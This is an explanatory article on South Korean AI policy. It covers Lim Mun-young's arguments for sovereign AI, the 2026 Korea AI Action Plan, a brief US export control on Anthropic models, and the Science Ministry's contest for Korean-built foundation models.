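# Lim Mun-young's case for Korean sovereign AI and domestic foundation models

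## Lim Mun-young's role in South Korea's AI policy

Lim Mun-young (임문영, also spelled Lim Moon-young, Im Moon-young and Im Munyoung) is a South Korean politician and former internet executive. From September 2025 to May 2026 he was full-time vice chair of the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential body that coordinates AI policy across ministries, and he has sat in the National Assembly since June 2026. As vice chair, he argued that Korea needs its own AI models, computing and data so that foreign suppliers cannot dictate price or access. Officials in many countries make a similar case, but Lim's matters because he spoke for the committee that wrote Korea's AI plan for every ministry, and because he had advised President Lee Jae Myung since Lee was a city mayor. The Science Ministry runs and funds the state contest for Korean-built models that Lim defended, and opened it in June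 2025, three months before he took office.

### The basic terms

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability in the world at a given time, so it can lose that status within months if a competitor releases a better one. Developers train and run large models on GPUs, chips that come mostly from the American company Nvidia. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with enough GPUs can run it on their own machines.

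Sovereign AI is a country's ability to build, run and control AI systems without needing foreign suppliers' consent. People disagree about how much has to be domestic. If a Korean ministry runs a Chinese open-weight model in a data centre in Seoul, the Chinese developer cannot switch the model off, but the ministry has to wait for that developer to publish the next version. If a Korean company trains a model on several thousand Nvidia GPUs without starting from another developer's parameters, it owns the model but depends on a foreign supplier for everything underneath it. Both cases count as sovereign AI under a loose definition but not under a strict one. Sovereignty also doesn't guarantee capability, since a model that a country owns outright can still be well short of the frontier.

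### From online services to the president's adviser

Lim is from Gwangju, in the south-west, and studied political science and international studies at Yonsei University in Seoul. He then worked at Korea PC Telecom and Nowcom, according to Asia Business Daily's *[6.3 Election] Lim Munyoung Wins Gwangsan B... AI Expert Enters National Assembly*. These companies were among Korea's first online businesses. When Lim announced his candidacy for the Assembly in May 2026, he cited his time operating Hitel and Naunuri, dial-up services that many Koreans used before the web, according to Asia Business Daily's *[6.3 Election] Im Munyoung, Gwangsan District Candidate*.

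Lim advised Lee Jae Myung on policy when Lee was mayor of Seongnam, a city next to Seoul, then governor of the surrounding Gyeonggi Province, and then a presidential candidate. During that time he also helped design digital and AI policy. When he joined the committee, he had run online services and knew President Lee's thinking. Ha Jung-woo, who now holds the post, by contrast previously headed the AI Innovation Center at Naver Cloud, part of Korea's largest internet company. The two defend much the same policy, but Ha speaks as someone who has led AI development.

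### Who decides what

Three bodies share AI policy under Lee. In late August 2026, 장 (2026), in *[종합] "李 정부 AI 라인 공백 끝났다"…배경훈·하정우·이해민 '3각축' 재가동 기대*, wrote that the presidential office coordinates across ministries, the committee sets medium- and long-term strategy, and the Science Ministry carries policy out.

| Body | Main task | Who has led it |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential office, AI Future Planning secretary | Plans AI policy and coordinates ministries | Ha Jung-woo until spring 2026; Lee Hae-min by late August 2026 |
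| National AI Strategy Committee | Sets strategy, aligns ministries' policies, reviews progress | President Lee as chair. Full-time vice chairs: Lim from September 2025, Bae Kyung-hoon from May 2026, Ha by August 31, 2026 |
| Science Ministry | Carries out policy; runs and funds the model project | Bae Kyung-hoon, who is also a deputy prime minister |

The division of roles is less clear in practice. Lim liked to describe the committee as the "central control tower" that keeps ministries from duplicating or contradicting one another, which is also coordination. Yet one of the stronger tools for that job was outside his office. Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee Ramps Up Activities* reported in September 2025 that a council of vice-ministerial AI officers, one from each ministry, monitors and evaluates how the ministries carry out AI policy, and that the presidential secretary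 chairs it. During Lim's term, that secretary was Ha until Ha left to run for office.

The president headed the committee on which Lim served. At its launch on September 8, 2025, the government assigned 34 private-sector experts to eight subcommittees, according to Asia Business Daily's *Presidential National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Committee Launched*. A steering committee met every two weeks. The committee also planned to review the government's proposed 10.1 trillion won AI budget for 2026 with the ministries before they announced their projects. In January 2026, the AI Basic Act, Korea's general law on AI, made the committee a statutory body.

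At the first plenary meeting, held on the day of the launch, the government reported plans for a National AI Computing Center, a joint venture with private companies that would secure 15,000 advanced GPUs by 2028 and 50,000 by 2030. To attract investors, it let private shareholders hold more than 70% of the venture, up from an earlier cap of 49%, and dropped a rule that half of the AI chips be Korean, putting more computing power soon ahead of more domestic content.

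### The Korea AI Action Plan

The committee's main product under Lim was the Korea AI Action Plan of February 2026, which is also the government's basic AI plan for 2026 to 2028. The published text, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), carries the names of the committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) and the Science Ministry. The committee had promised the plan for November 2025 and had a draft ready that month, after about a hundred meetings in three months, including an overnight debate. Briefings for 330 organisations and a round of public comment followed, and the second plenary approved the final version on February 25.

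It contains 99 tasks and 326 policy recommendations under three headings: an AI innovation ecosystem, an AI transformation of industry and government, and a "basic society" in which AI supports welfare, work and education. It aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. Most of the tasks have little to do with sovereignty and deal with self-driving freight, ship navigation, hospital records, military procurement, school curricula and a single website for all government services. Only four of the 99 are listed under securing AI models.

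Task 27 is the one that covers the Independent AI foundation model project (독파모 in Korean), the Science Ministry's elimination contest for Korean-built foundation models. It gives the ministry until the end of 2027 to obtain internationally competitive models based on Korean technology, and it makes those models the default base for national AI projects. The stated reason is that growing reliance on the models of particular countries or companies puts security, the economy and control of data at risk. Since the contest was already under way, the plan's main contribution lay in what surrounds it:

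- **Computing.** The Science Ministry is to lead the purchase of at least 50,000 GPUs by the end of 2028, two years sooner than the date given at the committee's launch. Korean AI chips, whose quota the government had just dropped, return as a purchasing scheme that the ministry must draw up in 2026 and complete in stages by 2030.
- **Data.** The Welfare Ministry is to work out how developers in the project can use the state's health data platform. The Science Ministry is to draft a law that lets projects of this kind train on copyrighted works in line with the existing fair-use rule, after talks with creators.
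- **Demand.** Ministries that commission models for manufacturing, finance or transport are to draw on the project's models too, and the Welfare Ministry is to plan an openly published medical model on top of them.

Any influence Lim himself had on the project was probably in the supply of inputs and customers. The ministry still set the contest's rules and chose the winners.

Korean governments have produced AI strategies before, but Lim stressed that this one would be different because its progress would be checked. He described the method in a March 2026 interview with Financial News, *The key task for becoming a Top 3 in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Each task has a deadline and a named body responsible for it. The committee checks progress regularly and is to report the results to the president and the public at the end of 2026. The results also feed into the yearly performance evaluation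 of ministries by the Office for Government Policy Coordination, which serves the prime minister. Lim said they would affect each ministry's budget as well, which would make the committee's recommendations harder to ignore.

The deadlines are tight. Of the 326 recommendations, 81 were due in the first quarter of 2026 and another 185 by the end of the year, leaving only 60 for 2027 or later. But many of the recommendations are for a ministry to write a further plan. The Science Ministry could meet its obligation on data centres by completing a "comprehensive plan" for them by June 2026, even if no construction had begun. Other items are harder to fulfil with documents alone, such as the 50,000 GPUs or a national superintelligence research institute that should open by the end of 2026. A high completion rate in the first year would therefore be better evidence of ministries' diligence than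 of the state of Korea's AI.

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, chaired the steering committee's review of the first quarter's results on May 14, 2026. This was awkward because his ministry leads on 121 of the recommendations, more than a third of the total and almost four times as many as the next ministry. Lim had left by then, and DigitalToday reported that day that Bae would serve as the committee's full-time vice chair in addition to his ministerial job.

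### From the committee to the National Assembly

Lim left to run for parliament in Gwangsan B, a district of Gwangju whose member had resigned to run for mayor. The ruling Democratic Party recruited him and decided to nominate him on May 6. Ha had already quit the presidential office to contest a seat in Busan, so two of the three main AI policy bodies lost their working heads within weeks, with no successors in place. Officials and companies worried about the gap, according to Financial News' *AI Policy Chiefs Enter Election Race, Raising Fears of a Leadership Vacuum* (2026). For example, a bill to ease the rules on AI data centres was stuck because the energy and trade ministries could not agree on it, the kind of dispute Lim's committee existed to settle.

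The committee could not pass laws either. While drafting the Action Plan, it first considered postponing the AI Basic Act because it found the regulatory clauses unclear and hard to comply with. A delay would have needed the Assembly's agreement, so the committee settled for proposing amendments afterwards. The party's leader, Jung Chung-rae, presented Lim's candidacy as an answer to this problem and said he hoped Lim and Ha would work on AI legislation together.

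Lim won the by-election on June 3 with 62.85% of the vote, against 16.24% for the runner-up from the Rebuilding Korea Party, while Ha lost in Busan. The result is weak evidence of what voters think of sovereign AI, because Gwangju is the Democratic Party's safest territory and Lim campaigned on what AI could bring to the city: chip factories, data centres, a renewable power grid and jobs that would keep young people from leaving.

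Ha then took Lim's old post. At his first press conference as vice chair, on August 31, he argued for Korean models by citing the risk of export controls and pointed to the American restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June, as The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* reported. He also asked whether the model project was still true to its purpose. A week later he said that experts from the committee would join the Science Ministry in revising how the project evaluates its contestants, which would involve the committee in running the contest, according to 안 (2026), in *하정우 "2030년까지 AI 골든타임…정책 연속성·실행력 중요*. Ha has followed the Action Plan on legislation. At the committee's third plenary, on November 6, he promised ministries a common direction for writing AI laws, centred on the AI Basic Act, as 조 (2026) reported in *하정우 부위원장 “AI기본법 중심으로 부처별 입법 일관성 강화*.

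As a legislator, Lim has so far focused more on getting AI into use than on who builds it. His first bill, from August 2026, would place young AI specialists in small and medium-sized companies, according to Edaily's *임문영 1호 법안 'K-FDE'…청년 AI 전문인력 제조업 현장 배치* (2026). They would work with experienced staff to turn unwritten know-how into data and software, and the state could pay some or all of the cost. *팔란티어 FDE 모델 벤치마킹"…임문영 의원, 산업 AI 전환 지원법 대표 발의* (남, 2026) explains that the idea comes from the American company Palantir, which sends its engineers to work inside customers' operations. Lim and his co-sponsors, 15 members in all, wrote the bill as an amendment to the existing law on digital transformation in industry.

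Lim took up sovereignty again in the research group he launched in the Assembly on October 26. The group has 35 members, 11 of them full and 24 associate, and shares the name "Future Transition" with the organisation that Lim headed before he joined the committee. 남 (2026) reported in *임문영 의원, 여야 35인과 '국회 AI 미래전환' 출범…산업AX·사회격차 해소 입법 추진* that one of its two main themes is a "Korean-style open full-stack AI strategy", which connects models, chips, data centres, cloud services and industrial applications. The other is how the gains are distributed. Lim warned at the launch that AI could raise productivity and still widen the gaps between companies, regions and classes. Ha, who attended, complained that during his first two months in the job, policies designed in Seoul were not reaching factories in the regions.

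## Lim's argument for domestic models, computing and data

Lim made his case most fully in two interviews, with Aju Business Daily on December 29, 2025 and with Financial News on March 9, 2026. The first deals with dependence on foreign suppliers, and the second mainly with building Korean companies. The English text of the December interview, *Korea confident in AI sovereignty* (2026), is an AI translation edited by AJP, Aju's English-language service, so it is good evidence of Lim's arguments but weaker evidence of his exact words.

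### Why Korea should have its own models

Lim argues that AI is becoming basic infrastructure. In March he said that AI was merging and transforming industries so fast that Korea could compete only if its ministries worked together. If tax offices, hospitals and factories come to rely on AI as they rely on electricity, losing access would disrupt their work. A country without its own technology is vulnerable when overseas companies raise prices or cut off supply, so Lim concludes that Korea should maintain its own models and also use foreign ones where they suit the job. He said that the point of sovereign AI is to have choice and control, and rejected the idea that it means using only domestic products.

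The conclusion holds only if the Korean model is good enough to switch to, a condition Lim left unstated. A foreign supplier can raise its price until customers would rather go elsewhere, so a Korean alternative limits the price only for work it can do. A second American supplier or a foreign open-weight model would also limit the price. A domestic model is most valuable where all foreign suppliers could become unavailable at once, or where data can't leave the country.

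Lim may not have thought that Korean models had to match the best. In a speech eleven days before the December interview, he said competition was shifting from model performance to industrial use, as The Asia Business Daily's *Im Moonyoung* (2025) reported. On that view, a model somewhat behind the frontier could still be worth having if factories and ministries can build on it, though it wouldn't replace a foreign model for work that only the strongest models can do.

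### The fighter-jet comparison

Lim compared AI to national defence to explain how Korea could use foreign technology and still be in control. Korea buys fighter jets from the United States but operates them itself.

This fits an open-weight model that runs in a Korean data centre, since the developer can't switch it off. Using a model over the internet is more like chartering a plane with a foreign crew, because the parameters stay on the vendor's servers and the vendor can refuse any request from Seoul.

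Korea still depends partly on the seller for jets it owns, because its air force needs spare parts and software updates. If the seller cut these off, the air force would gradually have to ground its fleet. An open-weight model would similarly become outdated without new versions.

Im, in *What are the minimum requirements for sovereign AI?*, offers a more exact test. Im Jin, a senior research fellow at the Korea Financial Research Institute, sets three conditions:

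- The country can keep its core AI functions going for some time after a foreign government or company cuts it off.
- Its own laws govern the data and the legal responsibility for the models.
- Its systems can run without foreign technical support and can switch to another model or other infrastructure.

A foreign model can meet all three if Koreans run it in Korea, while a Korean model that depends heavily on foreign chips and cloud services may fail the first. Lim's comparison therefore supports operating AI in Korea, but it doesn't show that Korea has to build the models, because Korea buys the jets in it. People who think foreign open-weight models are enough could make the same comparison. To justify building models, Lim would need another premise, such as the risk that foreign developers stop publishing their best ones.

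### The export control of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, less than six months after Lim's warning, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the concern was a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaws found with this method were minor and that other public models could also find them.

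Anthropic complied, but it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models remained available.

Korean users lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same Anthropic model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was especially good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic offered it to partners in a cybersecurity programme called Project Glasswing. The Korean partners were the Korea Internet & Security Agency, Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom. Two days after the order, the Science Ministry was still trying to find out from Anthropic what it covered (서, 2026, *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"*).

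On June 26 the US Commerce Department allowed about 100 companies and institutions to use Mythos 5 again, according to 문 (2026), in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 수출 통제 2주 만에 부분 완화*. The Korean partners were still shut out. The department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Reports differ on when the Korean partners got Mythos 5 back. 김 (2026), in *미국 정부 앤트로픽 클로드 수출 통제 해제*, wrote that the decision restored their access. 안 (2026), in *美정부, '앤트로픽 AI 수출통제' 해제*, reported on July 1 that the timing was still uncertain and that neither the Science Ministry nor SK Telecom had heard anything beyond Anthropic's public notice.

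The episode supports Lim's warning about cut-offs, but Lim had spoken of companies cutting supply, whereas Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers and the US government stopped it. That is arguably worse for Korea, because a better contract or a higher payment would not have helped. 심 (2026), in *AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유*, pointed out that being an American ally did not help either. Switching to another American company might not have fully solved the problem, since Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

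However, the interruption was short, and Koreans could still use Anthropic's other models. It was also no evidence about Lim's other worry, price increases. A Korean model would have helped only if it could do the same work, which for the Glasswing partners meant finding security flaws about as well as Mythos 5. The government began work on a specialised model only after the interruption. Park (2026) reported in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* that on July 16 Bae announced a plan to train existing Korean models on security data and have a cybersecurity model by the end of the year. Analysts Park cited thought a Korean frontier model would be much harder to build, because Korea is behind in software, computing capacity and large-scale training.

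The U.S. export controls probably did more than Lim's interviews to persuade sceptics. In December, Lim said that doubts about sovereign AI had given way to confidence, partly because of the government's GPU plans. But in June, a Science Ministry official said in The Asia Business Daily's *'Sovereign AI' Gains Momentum Amid U.S. Export Controls* that some people had doubted the model project because good foreign models were already available, and that the export controls had made the mood more positive. By then Lim had left the committee and others were making the public case. Bae, for example, said that a country without its own AI would end up depending on someone else.

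### Computing and the dependence on Nvidia

Nvidia announced the plans for 260,000 GPUs that had given Lim confidence at the end of October 2025, when Korea was hosting the APEC summit in Gyeongju. It was to supply up to 50,000 to the government, about 50,000 each to Samsung, SK Group and Hyundai Motor Group, and 60,000 to Naver, with deliveries running until 2030.

About four-fifths of the GPUs are therefore for private companies, which have uses of their own, such as chip production, cars and robots. Some will also train models, since SK and Naver both develop them. But the state can't simply assign these GPUs to the model project or to small businesses. It has its own share for those purposes, about as large as the purchase planned in the Action Plan.

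Like the fighter jet in Lim's comparison, a GPU already in a Korean data centre keeps working even if the seller stops deliveries. If the United States blocked new shipments, Korea could go on running its existing models but would find it increasingly hard to train competitive new ones. As 심 noted, American technology controls had concentrated on chips and chipmaking equipment until June, when the order to Anthropic extended them to a model for the first time. Buying 260,000 GPUs from Nvidia makes Korea less dependent on foreign models but more dependent on a single American company. Korea has some leverage because Samsung and SK hynix make memory chips that Nvidia needs.

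Lim's claims for Korean AI chips were ambitious but general. In December he called Korea one of the few countries with capabilities in everything from semiconductors to software, services and data. In March he told Financial News that unicorns, start-ups worth at least a billion dollars, were already on the market, and named Rebellions and FuriosaAI, which design AI chips, and Upstage, which builds models. He did not say in either interview that Korean chips could replace Nvidia's for training large models. Rebellions and FuriosaAI have concentrated on inference, which means running already trained models, and Korean chips could reduce dependence on Nvidia there first.

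The government has since tried to connect these pieces. In August 2026, KDI's *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026) described a Science Ministry package supporting Korean AI chips together with foundation models, cloud infrastructure and services. Ha, by then vice chair, promised to diversify the AI supply chain, according to The Financial News' *AI policy shifts from strategy to execution* (2026).

Chips also need buildings and electricity, and Lim said Korea had too little of either. He blamed a "technology debt" from 20 years of underinvestment. He proposed leaving data in the Seoul region, where most of it originates, and doing the heavy computing in the provinces. Training uses enormous amounts of power but doesn't have to be near users, so he would put the large training centres where power is plentiful. Inference often has to be fast, so he would put smaller centres for it in cities, though he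 wanted the government to stop them from spreading unchecked. Lim cited China, which processes data from its eastern regions in the power-rich west. He also suggested using AI to predict how energy supply varies by hour and season, and to distribute power accordingly.

Domestic infrastructure isn't necessarily reliable. In 2025 a fire at a government data centre in Daejeon damaged public trust in how the state runs its systems. Lim's committee responded by proposing tightening safety standards, moving sensitive data to private clouds, and creating a single body to oversee the government's AI infrastructure. Im Jin's third condition, the ability to switch to other infrastructure, is as useful against a fire as against an export ban.

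### Data and copyright

Korean developers also need data, and the main obstacle to getting it is within Korea. Foreign models may have learned too little from Korean material, and many organisations don't want to send sensitive data abroad, as The Asia Business Daily noted. Both are reasons to build models in Korea, if developers can get the material legally.

While preparing the Action Plan, the committee proposed a "use first, compensate later" principle, under which developers could train models on copyrighted works without prior permission and pay the owners afterwards. Developers would not have to find and negotiate with a huge number of owners before starting. Rights holders objected that they would lose control over their work. An owner who can't refuse at the start also has little bargaining power later, because the model already exists and removing one author's work from it is difficult.

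Lim replied in the March interview that people had misunderstood the proposal, which would not apply to all works. Where a market for the works exists, the government would support reasonable contracts and payment. Different rules would apply where no market has formed or where it is unclear who owns the rights. For example, owners could have a right to refuse. He added that social consensus mattered most.

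This narrows the proposal, but by how much depends on what counts as a market. People buy novels, songs and newspapers every day, while the sale of licences for AI training is much newer. Most professional work would still need a contract if ordinary sales count, but much of it might not if only training licences do. The rule could also prolong the lack of a market that it is meant to address, because developers who may use works without a contract have little reason to help create one. A right to refuse is weak protection too, since owners have to know about the training to object, and nobody is likely to object when the owner is unknown.

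Lim favoured an approach to some personal data similar to his approach to copyright. He wanted the government to provide welfare benefits without waiting for people to apply, which requires it to hold more information about them. He expected people to be included unless they opted out, again after society had reached a consensus.

### Companies, a "third zone" and cheap AI

In the March interview, Lim's main argument was economic. He wanted Korea to produce AI companies like OpenAI and Anthropic that would be larger than the country's leading exporters of chips, ships, steel and cars. He cited valuations of $840 billion for OpenAI and $380 billion for Anthropic, and said Korea had more than enough potential to produce companies the world market would recognise. By comparison, the Korean unicorns he named had passed the $1 billion valuation threshold.

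This aim is much more demanding than protecting against a cut-off. A backup model only has to be available and good enough for essential work in Korea, while a company on the scale of OpenAI has to win customers around the world, including those who could choose OpenAI instead. Korea could therefore build an adequate backup without building such a company. If it managed both, its foreign customers would have the same reason to worry about depending on Korea that Lim had to worry about depending on others.

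Lim also hoped that Korea would build an independent "third zone" between American and Chinese dominance. Earlier that December, Ha had instead described the goal as making Korea the undisputed number three in AI, with an alliance of middle powers as a possibility if it couldn't get there alone, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Aims for Standalone Global No. 3*. Korea could reach third place while running everything on American chips, but it is harder to see how a zone that depended on those chips would be independent.

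Lim looked for partners in the United Arab Emirates in February 2026. In a speech at the World Governments Summit in Dubai on February 3, he promised a Korean way of introducing AI across all industries, based on ethical rules that protect democratic values. Digital Today reported that on the same trip he discussed AI infrastructure and model development with the head of G42, the UAE's largest AI company. He also met the UAE's AI minister, and they agreed to advance cooperation through five joint working groups on subjects from chips and power grids to health care.

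In Abu Dhabi on February 5, Lim and the investment firm MGX discussed a sovereign AI ecosystem led by the two countries. They agreed to exchange delegations soon so that investors could assess Korean AI companies, according to Digital Today. The talks were at an early stage, and no contract or joint model was announced. The partners have close American ties, since MGX has invested in OpenAI and Microsoft has invested in G42. Lim also met a senior Oracle executive in Dubai and discussed working with global technology companies. These connections fit his view that sovereignty allows for foreign technology, but they make the "third zone" look more like a way to gain bargaining power than a separate supply chain.

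Lim's social aim was to keep advanced knowledge from being limited to people who could afford expensive subscriptions. He compared this to King Sejong's creation of the Korean alphabet, which made reading and writing accessible to ordinary people. He thought the government could go beyond AI vouchers by offering start-ups and small businesses language models, and models that also understand images, for free or at low cost. A restaurant owner could upload sales data, have AI prepare the tax return and track when health certificates expire, and ask it what to add to the menu for customers in their forties.

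The Science Ministry has a similar project called "AI for All". In June 2026 it was planning to choose companies to provide a Korean counterpart to ChatGPT, based on domestic models and open to everyone in the country, and it aimed to launch the service by the end of the year. But the restaurant owner already has free foreign alternatives. Anthropic made its new Claude Sonnet 5 the default model for non-paying users on the day the export controls ended. A Korean service would need to offer something extra, such as better knowledge of Korean tax rules or a connection to government records. Each use would also cost money. If the state pays, the service becomes a continuing public expense; if the companies pay, it will be harder for them to grow into the giants Lim hoped for.

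## The state competition to build Korean foundation models

A free national service needs good Korean models, and the Science Ministry's main way of getting them is the Independent AI foundation model project. When the ministry opened the project in June 2025, it wanted models with at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026). That summer it chose five consortia of companies and universities, each led by one company: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the game company NCSoft's subsidiary NC AI, and the start-up Upstage. Three of the five are still competing, and the ministry expects to name two finalists in mid-February 2027.

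### How the contest works

In each round, the teams build models with state support, and the ministry then has the models evaluated and drops the weakest team. The state mainly provides GPUs, along with training data and help with the cost of researchers. Each remaining team gets about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs in the second half of 2026, up from around 768 in the first half. Under the original plan, each finalist gets 1,000 GPUs throughout 2027.

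The second round, which ended in August 2026, had a maximum of 100 marks. 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, lists the parts, with the average of the four teams that took part and the best result:

| Part of the evaluation | Maximum | Average | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark | 25 | 9.48 | Motif Technologies, 11.9 |
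| Benchmark of Korea's National Information Society Agency | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Ten outside experts | 35 | 28.75 | LG AI Research, 29.5 |
| 49 heads of AI start-ups | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG AI Research, 7.6 |

The Korean benchmark covers seven areas, including maths, long texts, safety and command of Korean. The experts gave up to 10 marks for a team's strategy and technology, 10 for its results and plans, and 15 for its expected contribution to the wider economy. Only a quarter of the marks came from an international comparison, and none depended directly on how close a model came to 95% of the performance of the world's best models.

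### What counts as a Korean model

The project requires each team to train its model from scratch, without starting from another developer's trained parameters, so fine-tuning a foreign model doesn't qualify. A team may borrow an architecture, the plan for how the parameters fit together, because developers around the world publish and reuse these plans. The original rules didn't make clear whether every component had to be trained from scratch or only the central language model.

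This became a problem within days of the teams' first public presentation, on December 30, 2025. Critics compared the published models with Chinese ones and accused three teams of reusing foreign work:

- **Upstage.** The head of Sionic AI, another Korean start-up, alleged that Upstage had derived Solar Open from a model by the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. He had found close similarities in a small group of parameters that keep signals within a stable range. Upstage showed its training logs and intermediate versions in public and argued that these parameters look alike even in models that developers train separately. Its accuser then apologised.
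- **SK Telecom.** Critics said that A.X K1 resembled a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in its architecture and in the code that runs it. SK Telecom answered that this code had nothing to do with training and that it had trained the parameters from scratch.
- **Naver Cloud.** Its model processed images with a vision encoder, a component that turns pictures into numbers a language model can use. The encoder's parameters came from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver Cloud acknowledged this but said it had chosen a proven component for compatibility and efficiency, and had developed the core of the model itself.

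The ministry announced its decision on January 15, 2026. It accepted that developers commonly use open-source technology, but said they must at least reset and retrain the parameters for a model to count as independent. Naver Cloud scored high enough to stay in the contest, but the ministry eliminated it because of the encoder. NC AI was eliminated because its score was too low.

The ministry's rule is stricter than Lim's standard of choice and control. Naver used an encoder that Alibaba had already published, so Alibaba couldn't take Naver's copy away, and Naver could have replaced it later with its own. The rule is a better test of whether a Korean team can build every part of a model than of whether a foreign supplier could cut Korea off. It also doesn't cover the largest foreign component, the Nvidia GPUs that every team trains on.

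After two teams were eliminated, the ministry held an additional selection to fill the vacant place. Naver Cloud chose not to reapply. In February the place went to Motif Technologies, a start-up. According to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, five of the eight judges who selected it had judged earlier stages of the project, and three of those five had judged the round that removed Naver Cloud and NC AI. The ministry promised to look into the overlap.

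### Why Motif's elimination was contested

The ministry eliminated Motif on August 18, 2026, five days after its Motif 3 model led the Korean entries on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines nine tests of abilities such as coding, reasoning and scientific knowledge. Motif 3 scored 47, while Upstage's Solar Open2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 31, as 서 (2026) reported in *모티프 'Motif 3', 독파모 글로벌 평가 '1위'...업스테이지·SK텔레콤 2·3위*.

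*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the best model from any country other than the United States and China. But Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung explained that Motif did somewhat worse than the others on usability and applicability, which carried a lot of weight.

This could happen because of how the entries were marked. The ministry seems to have divided the index score by four to get a mark out of 25, since a quarter of Motif's 47 is 11.75 and it received 11.9. Its ten-point lead over Upstage was worth only about 2.5 marks, and its sixteen-point lead over LG about 4. The Korean benchmark could add little to that lead, because all the teams did well on it. But 5 marks separated the best team from the worst in the user evaluations, so a team that came last there could lose everything it had gained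 by building a much stronger model.

Upstage advanced without coming first in any of the five parts. That can be fair, since a team that is consistently second can outscore one that wins a single part. But the ministry didn't publish any team's total. It gave the average and the best mark for each part, and the gap between the best and worst teams in the three main categories, so outsiders can't tell how narrowly Motif lost or to whom. The missing totals are awkward for Bae, who headed LG AI Research before he became science minister, although outside experts and users marked the parts that LG won.

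Usability also tends to favour established companies, because a start-up without phone subscribers or a portal has fewer chances to show that people use its model. The ministry praised SK Telecom for large-scale commercial use of its model, and Upstage for integrating its model into the web portal Daum and working with the chip designer FuriosaAI. By May, LG's model was running in the phone assistant of its sister company LG Uplus, where it summarises calls and looks for signs of voice phishing, as 박 (2026) reported in *독자 AI 모델, 번역·소통·차량 등 확산…산업·일상 활용 모색*. SK Telecom was using its technology in cars.

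Whether the ministry chose well depends on what Korea wants the models for. If competition is shifting from performance to industrial use, as Lim argued in December 2025, it makes sense to reward the teams that already have users. If the aim is to have a replacement when Washington blocks a model like Mythos 5, raw ability matters more. According to 안 (2026), in *독파모 3강에 LG AI연구원·SKT·업스테이지⋯"격차 미세⋯고성능 GPU 확대 계획"(상보)*, the ministry itself said Motif came close to the leading global companies on difficult coding and agent benchmarks. A model needs those skills to find security flaws, as Mythos 5 does.

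Motif filed an objection. The ministry dismissed it on September 11 and said it would give specific reasons later. By then Bae had conceded that the project's evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". Ryu later acknowledged that the contest had stigmatised the companies it eliminated, but said limited resources had made intense competition unavoidable.

### The moving target

The 95% target rises whenever someone releases a better leading model. In July 2025, weeks after the project opened, Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4, a new model from the American company xAI, a score of 73. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models until then, had 70. Ninety-five per cent of o3's score is 66.5, and 95% of Grok 4's is 69.4, so the target for a Korean team aiming at the leader rose by almost three points before the ministry had chosen the contestants.

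Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in its index, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the ones from August 2026. Motif 3's score of 47 doesn't mean it was weaker than o3. Whether a model meets the target also depends on how hard the tests are. If two models score 95 and 100 on an easy test, the weaker one meets the target. On a harder test, the same two models might score 30 and 50, and the weaker one would miss it by a wide margin.

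Within the August 2026 version, the Korean scores are comparable. The world's top score was at least as high as Motif's 47, so dividing each team's score by 47 gives the highest share of the leader's performance it could possibly have reached:

| Model | Score | Highest possible share of the leader's score | Leader's score at which it would meet the 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | 47 | 100% | 49.5 or less |
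| Solar Open2 | 37 | 79% | 38.9 or less |
| A.X K2 | 35 | 74% | 36.8 or less |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | 66% | 32.6 or less |

None of the three models that advanced reached even 44.7 points, which is 95% of Motif 3's score. Motif 3 itself would have met the target only if the top model had scored within two and a half points of it, which is unlikely with nine places between them.

Model size doesn't settle the matter either. Solar Open2 has 250 billion parameters, about two and a half times as many as the model Upstage entered in the first round. The increase may have helped, but Solar Open2 still scored ten points below Motif 3. The ministry said that the gap between the Korean teams and the world's best had narrowed since January, and that all four had scored at least 31 points. That is progress, but the teams are still some way from the original goal.

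Ryu told reporters on October 2 that the ministry had described the project from the start as a game with a moving target and had expected to adjust its goals and methods, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*. The third round began in September 2026 and runs until the end of January, but officials were still discussing the judging criteria with the teams in early October. Ryu wanted the companies to confirm in writing that they had understood the final criteria.

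### The frontier AI programme

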